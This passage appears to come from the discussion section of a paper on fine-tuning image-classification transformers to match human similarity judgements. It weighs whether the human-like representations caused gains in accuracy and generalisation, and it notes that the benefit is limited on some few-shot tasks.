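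It is harder to tell whether becoming more human-like caused the improvement. The fine-tuning combined information from people with knowledge from a large teacher and extra practice in grouping ImageNet images. A weak student might learn a lot from a strong teacher even if the teacher contained no information about human judgements. The label-trained transformer started furthest from people on the broad categories and gained the most under distribution shift, but both explanations predict that.

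When an aligned network and an unaligned baseline disagreed about similarity, every participant agreed more often with the aligned network, while the baseline relied more on superficial features of style. This shows that alignment had added something people care about. A test of whether it also caused the gains in accuracy would compare student networks of the same teacher, with and without the transformation fitted to human judgements, on the same classification tasks.

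The kind of similarity probably mattered more than the amount. Before fine-tuning, the label-trained transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. A classifier needs this arrangement to learn "animal" from a few examples or to recognise new subtypes of a familiar category. The training therefore increased a kind of similarity that the tests depended on, whereas a general score such as CKA or RSA can rise without that kind increasing. Learning from one example did not improve in eight of the 40 cases, so a more human-like arrangement doesn't help with every task.
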